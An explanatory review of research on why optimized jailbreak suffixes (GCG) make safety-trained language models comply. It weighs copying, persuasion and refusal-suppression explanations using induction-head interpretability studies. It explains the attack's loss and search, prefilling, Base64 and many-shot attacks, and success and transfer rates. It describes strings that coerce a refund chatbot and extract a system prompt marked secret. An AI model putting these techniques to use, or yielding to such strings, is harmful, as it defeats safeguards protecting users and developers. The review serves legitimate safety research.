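# Copying or persuasion: how optimized jailbreak strings make language models comply

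## Optimized jailbreak strings and the competing explanations

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as a story, a character for the model to play, or an appeal to a worthy purpose, and a reader can usually guess why such a text might work. Since 2023, search programs have also generated them by appending a short string to a harmful request and altering the string piece by piece until the model complies. The resulting string, called an optimized suffix, tends to look like gibberish made of word fragments, stray punctuation and scraps of code, but a model that refuses the request alone will often answer it when the suffix is added.

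Researchers disagree about why optimized jailbreak strings make language models comply. To follow the disagreement, readers need a rough picture of what happens between the end of the user's message and the first word of the reply.

### How a chat model reads a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred predictions, each based on all the tokens before it, including those the model has already produced.

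To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers wrap each message in a chat template, a set of special marker tokens that show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that the model still receives one continuous sequence. Only the markers, not the architecture, separate the developer's instructions from anyone else's text.

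The last few template tokens, called the assistant-start tokens, close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model reads them just before it begins to answer. They are the same in every conversation, but the model's internal state at them depends on the prompt. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted such tokens partway through answers and found that the model's internal signal of harmfulness was much clearer there than at the last word of the answer itself.

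That internal state is a vector, a long list of numbers, and every token position has one. It is called the residual stream because each layer of the model adds something to it and passes it on. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, write the update at position $j$ in layer $\ell$, in simplified form, as

$$X_j^{(\ell)} = X_j^{(\ell-1)} + Y_j^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(X_j^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

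The MLP term uses only the vector at position $j$. The term $Y_j$ comes from the attention heads. Each head multiplies a transformed copy of the vector at each earlier position by a weight between 0 and 1, then adds the results at position $j$. Attention is therefore the only way information moves from one token to another, so a suffix can affect the answer only through heads that read from its positions. This makes the problem much more tractable than the strings' appearance suggests.

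### How safety training produces refusal

A model first learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. According to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), safety training usually means fine-tuning on human preferences and on feedback from other AI systems. Companies may put filters around the model, but the model itself has no separate component that checks requests. It generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, and training has made refusals very probable after harmful requests.

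*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, so a model that begins to comply tends to continue. Prefilling exploits this weakness. Someone with access to the model's side of the conversation writes the first words of its answer, such as "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. In ordinary text, a passage that opens this way rarely turns into a refusal.

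If shallow safety training is the cause, deeper training should help, and it does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training schedule that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the response, on average 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The models also resisted prefilling better.

### The search and its loss

Most chatbot users cannot write the model's half of the conversation, so Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for a string in the user's half that would make the model produce the compliant opening itself. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), produced most of the suffixes that researchers have since analyzed.

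GCG starts from a target opening, a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Let $x_{1:n}$ be everything the model reads, template and suffix included, and let $x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}$ be the $H$ tokens of the target opening. The loss, the number that the search tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big),$$

where the probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If the model would produce the opening one time in a million, the loss is about 13.8. At one time in two it is about 0.7.

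This number is hard to lower because tokens are discrete and can only be replaced, not adjusted slightly. Trying every swap at every position would take far too long. GCG instead uses the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly how much each swap would help, and shortlists the most promising ones. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the single swap that lowers the loss most, and repeats. To find a suffix that would work on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over several requests and several models.

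The loss does not include the harmful content. The search only looks for a string that gets the model to produce the opening of a response, and the attacker relies on the model to write the rest.

### Why the loss leaves the mechanism open

The formula scores a suffix only by how probable it makes the opening. It has no term for readability, meaning, or what happens in the layers between input and output, so any string that lowers the loss is acceptable, however it does so.

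Zou and colleagues ran into this when choosing their target. If they had asked only for an agreeable first word, the search could have succeeded with a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke. The reply would have started with "Sure" and contained nothing harmful. A target opening that repeats the request rules out that solution, but not others. *Claudini* (2026), a paper in which AI agents designed new search algorithms, includes an exercise whose target was a sequence of random tokens. One known solution is to instruct the model to repeat the target. Of the agents tested, only GPT-5.5 found it; the other searches lowered the same loss by other means. A plain instruction and an opaque string can therefore satisfy the same objective equally well, and a low loss doesn't show which one the search found.

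Reading the strings also does little to settle which explanation is right. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to make AI agents obey instructions hidden in the material they read, and most of what it produced was token noise. However, one successful string contained a fragment that reads like an agreement to send an email, the action the attacker wanted. The model may have responded to that meaning, or the fragment may have had the right numerical effect and resembled an agreement only by accident, since a reader who looks for sense in thousands of strings will find some.

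There is also evidence that suffixes do more than produce the opening words that the loss targets. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Google's small Gemma 2 model, each for a single harmful request. Most of them also worked on at least 2% of a set of 741 other requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Stronger evidence came from combining suffixes with prefilling, where the opening is already written into the answer. Many of the GCG suffixes made prefilling succeed more often than a meaningless filler string did. A suffix that only served to produce the opening should not help here, so these suffixes are still affecting the model after the first words are in place.

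### Ablation and patching

Researchers can't identify the mechanism from the loss or the text of a suffix, so they intervene on the model while it runs. They rely mainly on two methods.

Ablation means removing an internal signal and checking whether the behaviour persists. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists several ways to do this: setting the signal to zero, setting it to its average, filling it with random values, or replacing it with its value on some other input. The choice matters because zero may be a value that never occurs when the model runs normally, so a breakdown could be due more to later layers receiving an unusual input than to the loss of the signal. A narrower version for attention, called knockout, stops particular positions from attending to particular others and leaves everything else running.

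Patching replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with a vector recorded in a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that the technique has several other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter records the internal vectors during the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again and overwrites the vector at one layer and one token position with the recorded one. If the model now answers "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the information that mattered was somewhere else. Researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, because a single patch proves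 very little.

The same procedure can test jailbreaks if the landmarks are replaced with two versions of a harmful request, one with a suffix that works and one with a suffix that fails. If a patch turns the failure into a success, the patched signal is sufficient for the attack. Ablation tests whether the attack needs that signal. A signal can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance when the model has two routes to the same answer, so a convincing explanation of how a suffix works needs both kinds of result.

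### Copying, persuasion, or neither

According to the copying explanation, a suffix works by making the model repeat or continue material already in the prompt. Language models contain attention heads that specialise in this, called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. A suffix might activate these heads so that the model produces the compliant opening as the continuation of a pattern, with little influence from the content of the request.

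According to the persuasion explanation, the suffix works as a message that the model interprets much as it would a handwritten jailbreak. The message could be a role to play, a claim of authority, a command or a disguise for the request. A model may find meaning in token fragments that look like gibberish to people, so the suffix's unreadability does not by itself rule out this explanation.

A suffix could also work without copying or conveying anything, by weakening the signals inside the model that refusal depends on. One such signal is a refusal direction in the residual stream, and removing it stops the model from refusing. A suffix might weaken such a signal by, for example, supplying most of what attention writes at the assistant-start tokens, leaving little contribution from the harmful request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*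 (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. Across four models, suffixes that pushed the internal state further away from the refusal direction succeeded more often on requests they had not been optimized for.

These accounts overlap. A role-play message that the model understands may still work by weakening the refusal signal, in which case persuasion is the cause and suppression is the last step. The disagreement is over whether the model has to interpret the suffix as something meaningful before it stops refusing.

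Part of the vocabulary for this argument comes from Wei and colleagues, who studied handwritten jailbreaks in the same month that GCG appeared. They proposed two ways safety training fails. In the first, competing objectives, a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. In one attack, they instructed the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. Instruction training rewards following a harmless instruction, and a refusal is unlikely text after such a phrase. The wording of the phrase mattered, because GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers when they changed it to a bare greeting.

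They called the other failure mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can be competent with a kind of input in which it has never learned to refuse harmful requests. Their clearest example was Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits that look meaningless to a person. GPT-4 could read Base64 requests and answered ones that it refused in plain English. Attacks that exploited the two failures succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried on the early 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Those versions are no longer in use, but researchers still use the concepts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization with attacks that combine several techniques. Its hypothesis is that a model can resist each technique alone but fail against the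 combination.

Neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization settles which explanation of optimized suffixes is right. Competing objectives fits both copying and persuasion, since continuing a text and obeying instructions are both among the objectives in play. Mismatched generalization narrows the explanations even less. A gibberish suffix lies outside ordinary safety training, but it could work by carrying a message that the model can interpret and safety training never covered, as with Base64, or by leaving the refusal signal too weak to act, with no message involved.

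### How well the strings work now

The figures that made GCG famous are now dated. In 2023, Zou and colleagues obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open chat model with light safety training. They reported success rates of up to 84% when they transferred their strings to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. Published results vary widely even for a single old model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects reports of GCG's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer) on Llama-2-7B, which range from 23.7% to 88%.

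Reported success rates vary partly because researchers count successes differently. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same attacks in two ways. Counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 93.3% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. When GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful, the rate fell to 62.6%. By this stricter measure, the rate was 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The search budget was modest, and the models differ in much besides size, so the decline cannot be attributed to scale alone.

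Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Risk Under Pressure* by attacking three sizes of one model family. Within ten search steps, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 81% of those to the 3B version and 73% of those to the 7B. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), whose suffixes target the model's internal refusal signal, also reports less success on larger models and suggests that they may spread refusal over more directions.

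Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more vulnerable to GCG but less vulnerable to readable jailbreaks that another language model wrote and revised. GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, while that of the readable jailbreaks fell from 98% to 75%. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but these opposite changes would be surprising if optimized suffixes were simply persuasion in an unfamiliar form.

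As search methods improve, attackers who can run the model themselves keep achieving higher success rates. In *Claudini*, the best published method had a 48% success rate against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, while the best AI-designed method had an 80% success rate.

Getting a string that works on one model to work on another is much harder. As early as 2024, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* found no reliable transfer to models trained on human preferences, not even from the 7B to the 13B version of Llama 2. The most useful recent figures are from Hofer and colleagues, who tried strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. Their attacks were meant to make an agent carry out planted instructions, not to overcome refusal, so the figures are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

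| Model | Strings found for one task | Strings found for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

For jailbreaks specifically, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a 15% success rate on Qwen3-8B with strings found on another model. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity of models' internal representations with how well GCG strings transferred between them, mostly on older open models. Within a family, strings transferred better between models with more similar representations, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was weakly negative. An attacker can make up for poor transfer by trying many generated suffixes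 on each request. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) did this and succeeded at least once on 45% of requests to GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

The strings' poor transfer between models is weaker evidence against persuasion than it looks. The argument is that a message should work on any model that can read it, whereas a string that exploits accidents of one model's weights should fail on other models. But messages do not always transfer either. Hofer and colleagues found that plainly worded claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but largely failed against GPT-5, which could certainly read them. When a string fails on a stronger model, it may be meaningless to that model, or the model may have interpreted it correctly and still refused.

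## How induction heads copy text

The copying explanation relies on a circuit that researchers understand unusually well. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* after analyzing very small language models with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The circuit needs two heads, one in each layer, which together let a model repeat a passage from earlier in its prompt, even if the passage is meaningless.

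### The two-head circuit

In the five-token prompt A B C D A, where each letter stands for any token, B is a sensible guess for the next token because it followed A the first time. A single attention head has trouble making that guess because it would have to attend to position 2 based on the token at position 1, and the vector at position 2 initially contains no information about the token before it.

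At each position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer attends mostly to the position just before and writes a record of that token into the residual stream. Each position then carries information about both its own token and the one before it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Mark | none | after A | after B | after C | after D |

The induction head sits in the later layer. At position 5 the current token is A, and the head attends to the earlier position marked "after A". That is position 2, which holds B, so the head raises the probability of B. If the model outputs B, B becomes the current token and the head attends to position 3, which is marked "after B" and holds C, so C becomes more likely. By repeating this step, the circuit can reproduce a passage of any length, one token at a time. When nothing matches, the head attends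 to the first token of the prompt and adds very little.

The rule is the same for any tokens A and B. The pair doesn't need to have appeared in the training data, so the circuit works on gibberish as well as on English. If A has appeared several times with different tokens after it, matching on A alone doesn't determine which token to copy, and some models develop heads that match on more than one preceding token.

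The heads in a layer run in parallel, so the mark has to come from an earlier layer than the head that reads it. A model with one layer should therefore fail at induction. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) compares ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. One-layer models of both kinds stayed near zero on a test of induction throughout training. Models with two or three layers went from near zero to strong induction after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps.

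Other versions of the circuit exist. There is evidence that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has one in which the first head finds earlier copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the second head attends to the next position. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLP layers, but it still retrieves a token by matching what came before it.

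### The query-key and output-value parts

Elhage and colleagues split the work of an attention head into two parts, one that sets where the head attends and one that sets what it moves from there. Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$. To decide how much position $j$ attends to position $i$, the head computes a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$ and a key $k_i = W_K x_i$, and compares them. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention weight is

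$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{m \le j} \exp(q_j \cdot k_m)}.$$

This is the query-key part. The output-value part transforms the vector at each source position, and the head adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at position $j$:

$$\sum_{i \le j} a_{ji}\, W_O W_V\, x_i.$$

In an induction head, the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ extract different information from the same position. At position 2, $W_K$ extracts the mark for the preceding token, A, so the key matches the query from the A at position 5. $W_V$ extracts the token at position 2 itself, B, which the head copies to position 5. Elhage and colleagues call the shifted key the central trick of the circuit.

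The split has a side effect, observed in one-layer models. If a head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. When the head attends to "keep", what it adds depends only on "keep" and the amount of attention, so it cannot adjust its contribution to suit the current word ("in" or "at").

Many heads copy without being induction heads. In one single-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. Those heads attended to tokens that could plausibly come next in general, regardless of what had followed the current token earlier in the text. The induction circuit also uses what followed the current token earlier, which makes its predictions much more confident.

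Even in these tiny models, Elhage and colleagues had trouble defining copying precisely. They settled on a summary statistic, whether the output-value part has mostly positive eigenvalues, but did not treat it as proof. Mostly positive eigenvalues mean roughly that groups of tokens raise their own probability. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than the tokens themselves, which helps with pronouns and verb endings.

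### The two defining measures

Reading a circuit from a large model's weights is impractical, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by what they do on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. Random tokens make this a strict test because facts about language, such as which words tend to go together, don't help a model predict them.

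A head has to pass on two measures. The first, prefix matching, is whether it attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the score for a sequence $r_1 \dots r_s\, r_1 \dots r_{s-1}$ as

$$\frac{1}{s-1} \sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\; i+1},$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention weight from the second occurrence of $r_i$ to the token that followed its first occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1.

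The second measure, copying, is whether the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

A head can score high on prefix matching without copying the token it attends to. In a normally trained model with a billion parameters, Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and found that two of them made the correct token less likely. Researchers call these anti-induction heads because they attend to the right place but lower the probability of the token there. An attention map that shows a head attending from the model's answer back to a matching part of the prompt therefore does not by itself establish copying.

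### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model's ability to use its context comes from this circuit. They measured that ability with the in-context learning score, the model's average loss on the 500th token of a text minus its average loss on the 50th. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more context, so the score is normally negative, and a more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra context.

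In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew suddenly. It was under 0.15 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms) until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on geometric average. The final gap was about the same in models of very different sizes.

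Induction heads formed during the same period of training, when the loss curve also has a visible bump. Individual predictions changed in ways that fit the circuit well. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

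This timing could be a coincidence or the result of a shared cause, so Olsson and colleagues tried two interventions. One changed the architecture to let each head blend the key at a position with the key from the position before, so the model no longer needed a previous-token head. If induction causes the gap, one-layer models with this change should also show it, and they did. Deeper models showed the gap earlier in training than they had without the change.

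The other intervention was to ablate the induction heads. In small models without MLP layers, this eliminated almost all of the gap. That is strong causal evidence, and models this simple have hardly any other mechanism that could be responsible. In small models with MLP layers, ablation also reduced the gap a lot, but the result is harder to interpret because MLP layers can transform the heads' output and one head can compensate for the loss of another.

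Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. For those models they relied mostly on timing, since induction heads formed in the same window of training in which in-context learning improved, and they had only about 15 snapshots per training run to establish this. They also noted a plausible shared cause, which is that a model may learn during this window to combine heads in different layers, with induction heads as just one of several results. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational.

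Şahin and colleagues later tested the link by training models with a much weaker training signal for copying. They excluded a token from the training loss whenever the circuit could have predicted it because the same pair of tokens had already occurred in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the resulting model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for a normal model. A control model with the same number of tokens excluded at random positions scored 93.5%, so the drop came from excluding the repetitions rather than from training on fewer tokens.

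The model that had mostly lost the ability to copy could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require a model to come up with its own answer, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so part of the normal model's success had come from repeating answers in the prompt.

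The in-context learning score, by contrast, improved suddenly in the normal model and got worse over training in the model with little copying. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed it using only tokens that induction could not have predicted, the normal model's sudden improvement disappeared. The improvement therefore mostly reflects the model starting to copy. These models are small, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models behaved similarly.

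### Heads that match by meaning

Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 40-layer model that passed both tests on random tokens and also matched patterns more abstract than exact repetition. One attended from a sentence in one language to the corresponding next word of its translation. Another handled lines that contained pairs such as a month and an animal, or a colour and a fruit, and ended in a number that depended on the two categories. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to a different type. These heads seem to follow the same rule as before, with "similar to A" in place of "identical to A".

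Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, describe semantic induction heads, which go beyond literal copying. An ordinary induction head raises the score of the token it attends to, while a semantic induction head raises the score of a related word, such as "writing" when it attends to "pen". In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, between 5 and 15 heads represented each type of relationship the researchers tested. These heads appeared at about the same time in training as the ability to discover a rule from examples. This is again evidence from timing.

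In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) give the best causal evidence that copying by meaning has its own mechanism. They reasoned that a head that copies one token at a time can only help predict the next token, while a head that copies a whole word should also help predict the token after that. They repeated a passage that ended in a word of several tokens, patched the output of one head at a time into a run where the passage had not appeared before, and measured whether the word's second token became more likely. The heads that made it more likely, which they call concept induction heads, tend to attend to the end of a word. If "windowpane" is split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token induction head about to copy it attends to "window", while a concept induction head attends to "ane".

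Ablating the token heads in Llama-2-7B left the model unable to copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and supply synonyms. When the concept heads were ablated instead, the model got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy nonsense tokens. It could copy lists of ordinary English words after either ablation, since either group of heads is enough for that task. Results were similar in two other models and less clear in a fourth, Pythia-6.9B.

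When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads, models that had been copying a sentence began to paraphrase it. Given a short piece of Python to copy, Llama-3-8B produced code that did the same thing with a different construction. Feucht and colleagues also moved a meaning from one prompt to another by taking the concept heads' outputs while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patching them into a run that was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

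Ablating induction heads is therefore two separate tests for optimized suffixes. A suffix that makes the model reproduce a string token by token should depend on the token heads, but one carrying content that the model retrieves by meaning could still work without them.

### Function-vector heads and learning from examples

In-context learning in language models usually means few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model does the next one. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also explain this. Later work points mainly to a different kind of head.

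In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation, called a function vector, of whatever task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If the examples pair words with their opposites, adding the resulting vector to the model's internal state makes the model give opposites even in an unrelated prompt with no examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studies what each example contributes by extracting such vectors from single prompts, whereas earlier work usually averaged over many.

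Researchers locate function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, then replacing one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If the correct answer becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task. This test does not measure whether the head attends to a matching token.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure hardly overlapped, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. But function-vector heads tended to have fairly high induction scores, and induction heads tended to have fairly high function-vector scores. Earlier ablations of induction heads had therefore also removed some function-vector heads.

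Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the opposite. In models above a billion parameters, removing the induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads hurt it badly, and the difference grew with model size. In all but the smallest models, induction heads mattered more for the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500, although this difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the earlier disagreement came from calling both measurements "in-context learning".

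The split has held up in later work. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models of about 3 billion parameters: a standard model, one that had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran some of its layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads and the loss gap more on induction heads. But on both measures, the two unusual models relied on induction heads more than the standard one did. How much a model depends on copying can therefore vary with how its developers built it, even at the same size.

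Function-vector heads may also develop from induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training and then change, but never the reverse. They conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. Results from Şahin and colleagues count against the strong version of this idea, because function-vector heads developed in models they trained to copy less, even though those models had few induction heads and showed no abrupt change.

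Feucht and colleagues found that concept heads supply the content and function-vector heads supply the task. Patching the concept heads between two translation prompts changed which word the model translated but not the output language. Patching the function-vector heads changed only the language. A jailbreak could in principle work through either group, by supplying content for the response or by changing the task the model performs on the request.

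Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer that were not trained to refuse requests. It shows which mechanisms language models have, but not whether a suffix uses them in a safety-trained chatbot.

### Three senses of copying

Discussions of jailbreaks use "copying" for at least three behaviours, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Literal copying is the narrowest kind of copying. The model uses the induction circuit to output tokens that are already in the prompt, in the same order. A suffix can work this way only if the prompt contains the tokens to be copied. The target opening only partly meets this condition, because the words it repeats from the request are in the prompt, but its agreeable first words are not, unless the search happened to put them or something close to them in the suffix.

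A model can follow a pattern in examples even when no text repeats. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, the model will name the next capital, even if it appears nowhere in the prompt. The model carries over the task from the examples, and function-vector heads matter more for this than induction heads do. Many-shot attacks, which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying, are pattern-following of this kind, at least in form. A short suffix of token fragments contains no such examples, so it fits this description less naturally.

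Fluent continuation is the broadest sense of copying, and arguably not copying at all. Prefilling relies on it, because the model continues from a compliant opening using patterns from its training data, which do not have to appear in the prompt. Researchers have no small, well-understood circuit for continuation comparable to the induction circuit, although *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses the term "continuation heads" for heads whose removal makes a jailbreak succeed less often. Because this definition is based on a head's effect on the attack, a head can qualify without matching a prefix or copying a token.

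## Whether attack strings work by copying or continuation

If optimized suffixes work by literal copying, pieces of the target opening should turn up in the suffixes themselves, and sometimes they do.

### Strings that contain their target

The clearest cases come from *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which used GCG to make Llama-2 chat models misbehave in many ways besides answering harmful requests. In one experiment, the model played a car dealer's customer-service chatbot and was told never to give refunds. A customer asked for one, and 64 optimized tokens followed the question. The target was a sentence that gladly agrees to a full refund and asks for bank details, and the model produced it every time.

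The string contains most of the target's words, misspelled, run together and out of order among brackets and scraps of code. Other searches for the same target produced similar strings. GCG presumably kept these fragments because they made the target more likely.

The two-head induction circuit can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts whatever followed a token earlier, which is usually the wrong word in a scrambled string. The fragments fit a looser kind of copying better. Many heads raise the probability of any token they attend to, and the model's knowledge of English could then put the words in order. Heads that copy by meaning might handle the misspellings.

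Geiping and colleagues also restricted the tokens that the search could use. A string without letters can't spell out any part of a refund offer, and the one they report did badly at that task. The restriction alone doesn't explain this, because letter-free strings did very well at making the model recite its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions at the start of the conversation.

| Tokens allowed in the string | Refund offer (mostly absent from the prompt) | System prompt (already in the prompt) |
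|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ASCII characters | 91–100% | 69–73% |
| No letters | 10% | 80% |

The figures are the average share of the target that Llama-2-7B-chat reproduced in its output over 50 samples. They come from only a few strings, but the pattern is what we would expect from copying, where a string has to supply the target's words if the prompt lacks them and otherwise only has to start the copying.

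The system-prompt strings are also the best evidence that gibberish can trigger literal copying. They worked despite an instruction to keep the prompt secret, and they worked on system prompts that weren't used in the search, so the model could only have gotten the text from the prompt itself. Jailbreaks are harder to explain as copying, because the harmful answer isn't in the prompt and the model has to compose it.

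Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Rapid Optimization for Jailbreaking LLMs via Subconscious Exploitation and Echopraxia* that models also tend to comply when a prompt asks them to repeat text. Asking for repetition alone, however, succeeded only about 16% of the time.

Other strings in the same collection work without containing fragments of the target. One, made entirely of Chinese characters that make no sense to a Chinese reader, gets the model to output a particular web address. The model had probably seen that address in training, but Geiping and colleagues got the same result with an address that was new to it. They also show a string of only punctuation and symbols that gets the model to agree to a harmful task. Neither string could have contained a readable piece of its target. Target fragments therefore seem to be one solution the search finds when the vocabulary allows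 it, and Geiping and colleagues saw no evidence that any of the strategies they identified was necessary.

### How much gibberish overlaps with its target

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) counted fragments across a much larger set of strings, which gives a better idea of how common they are than a few striking examples. The study used GCG to search for 20-token prompts that would make a model output each of 800 target sentences exactly. The targets came from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of harmful texts, and the models were the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat and Vicuna.

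On average, only about two of the 20 tokens also occurred in the target. Prompts with more shared tokens were hardly more likely to succeed (correlation 0.06, p = 0.09). Even if the correlation is real, overlap accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in success.

This is strong evidence against exact copying of the target, and weaker evidence against looser copying. The count includes only identical tokens, so it would miss misspelled or translated words, and with them much of what makes the refund strings look like scrambled targets. Those strings were also over three times as long, which left more room for fragments.

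Cherepanova and Zou also found that prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens such as "wiki", though these terms never appeared in the target sentences. Prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". A label for the source gives the model no sentence to copy, but it can make that kind of text more likely to come next, which is fluent continuation.

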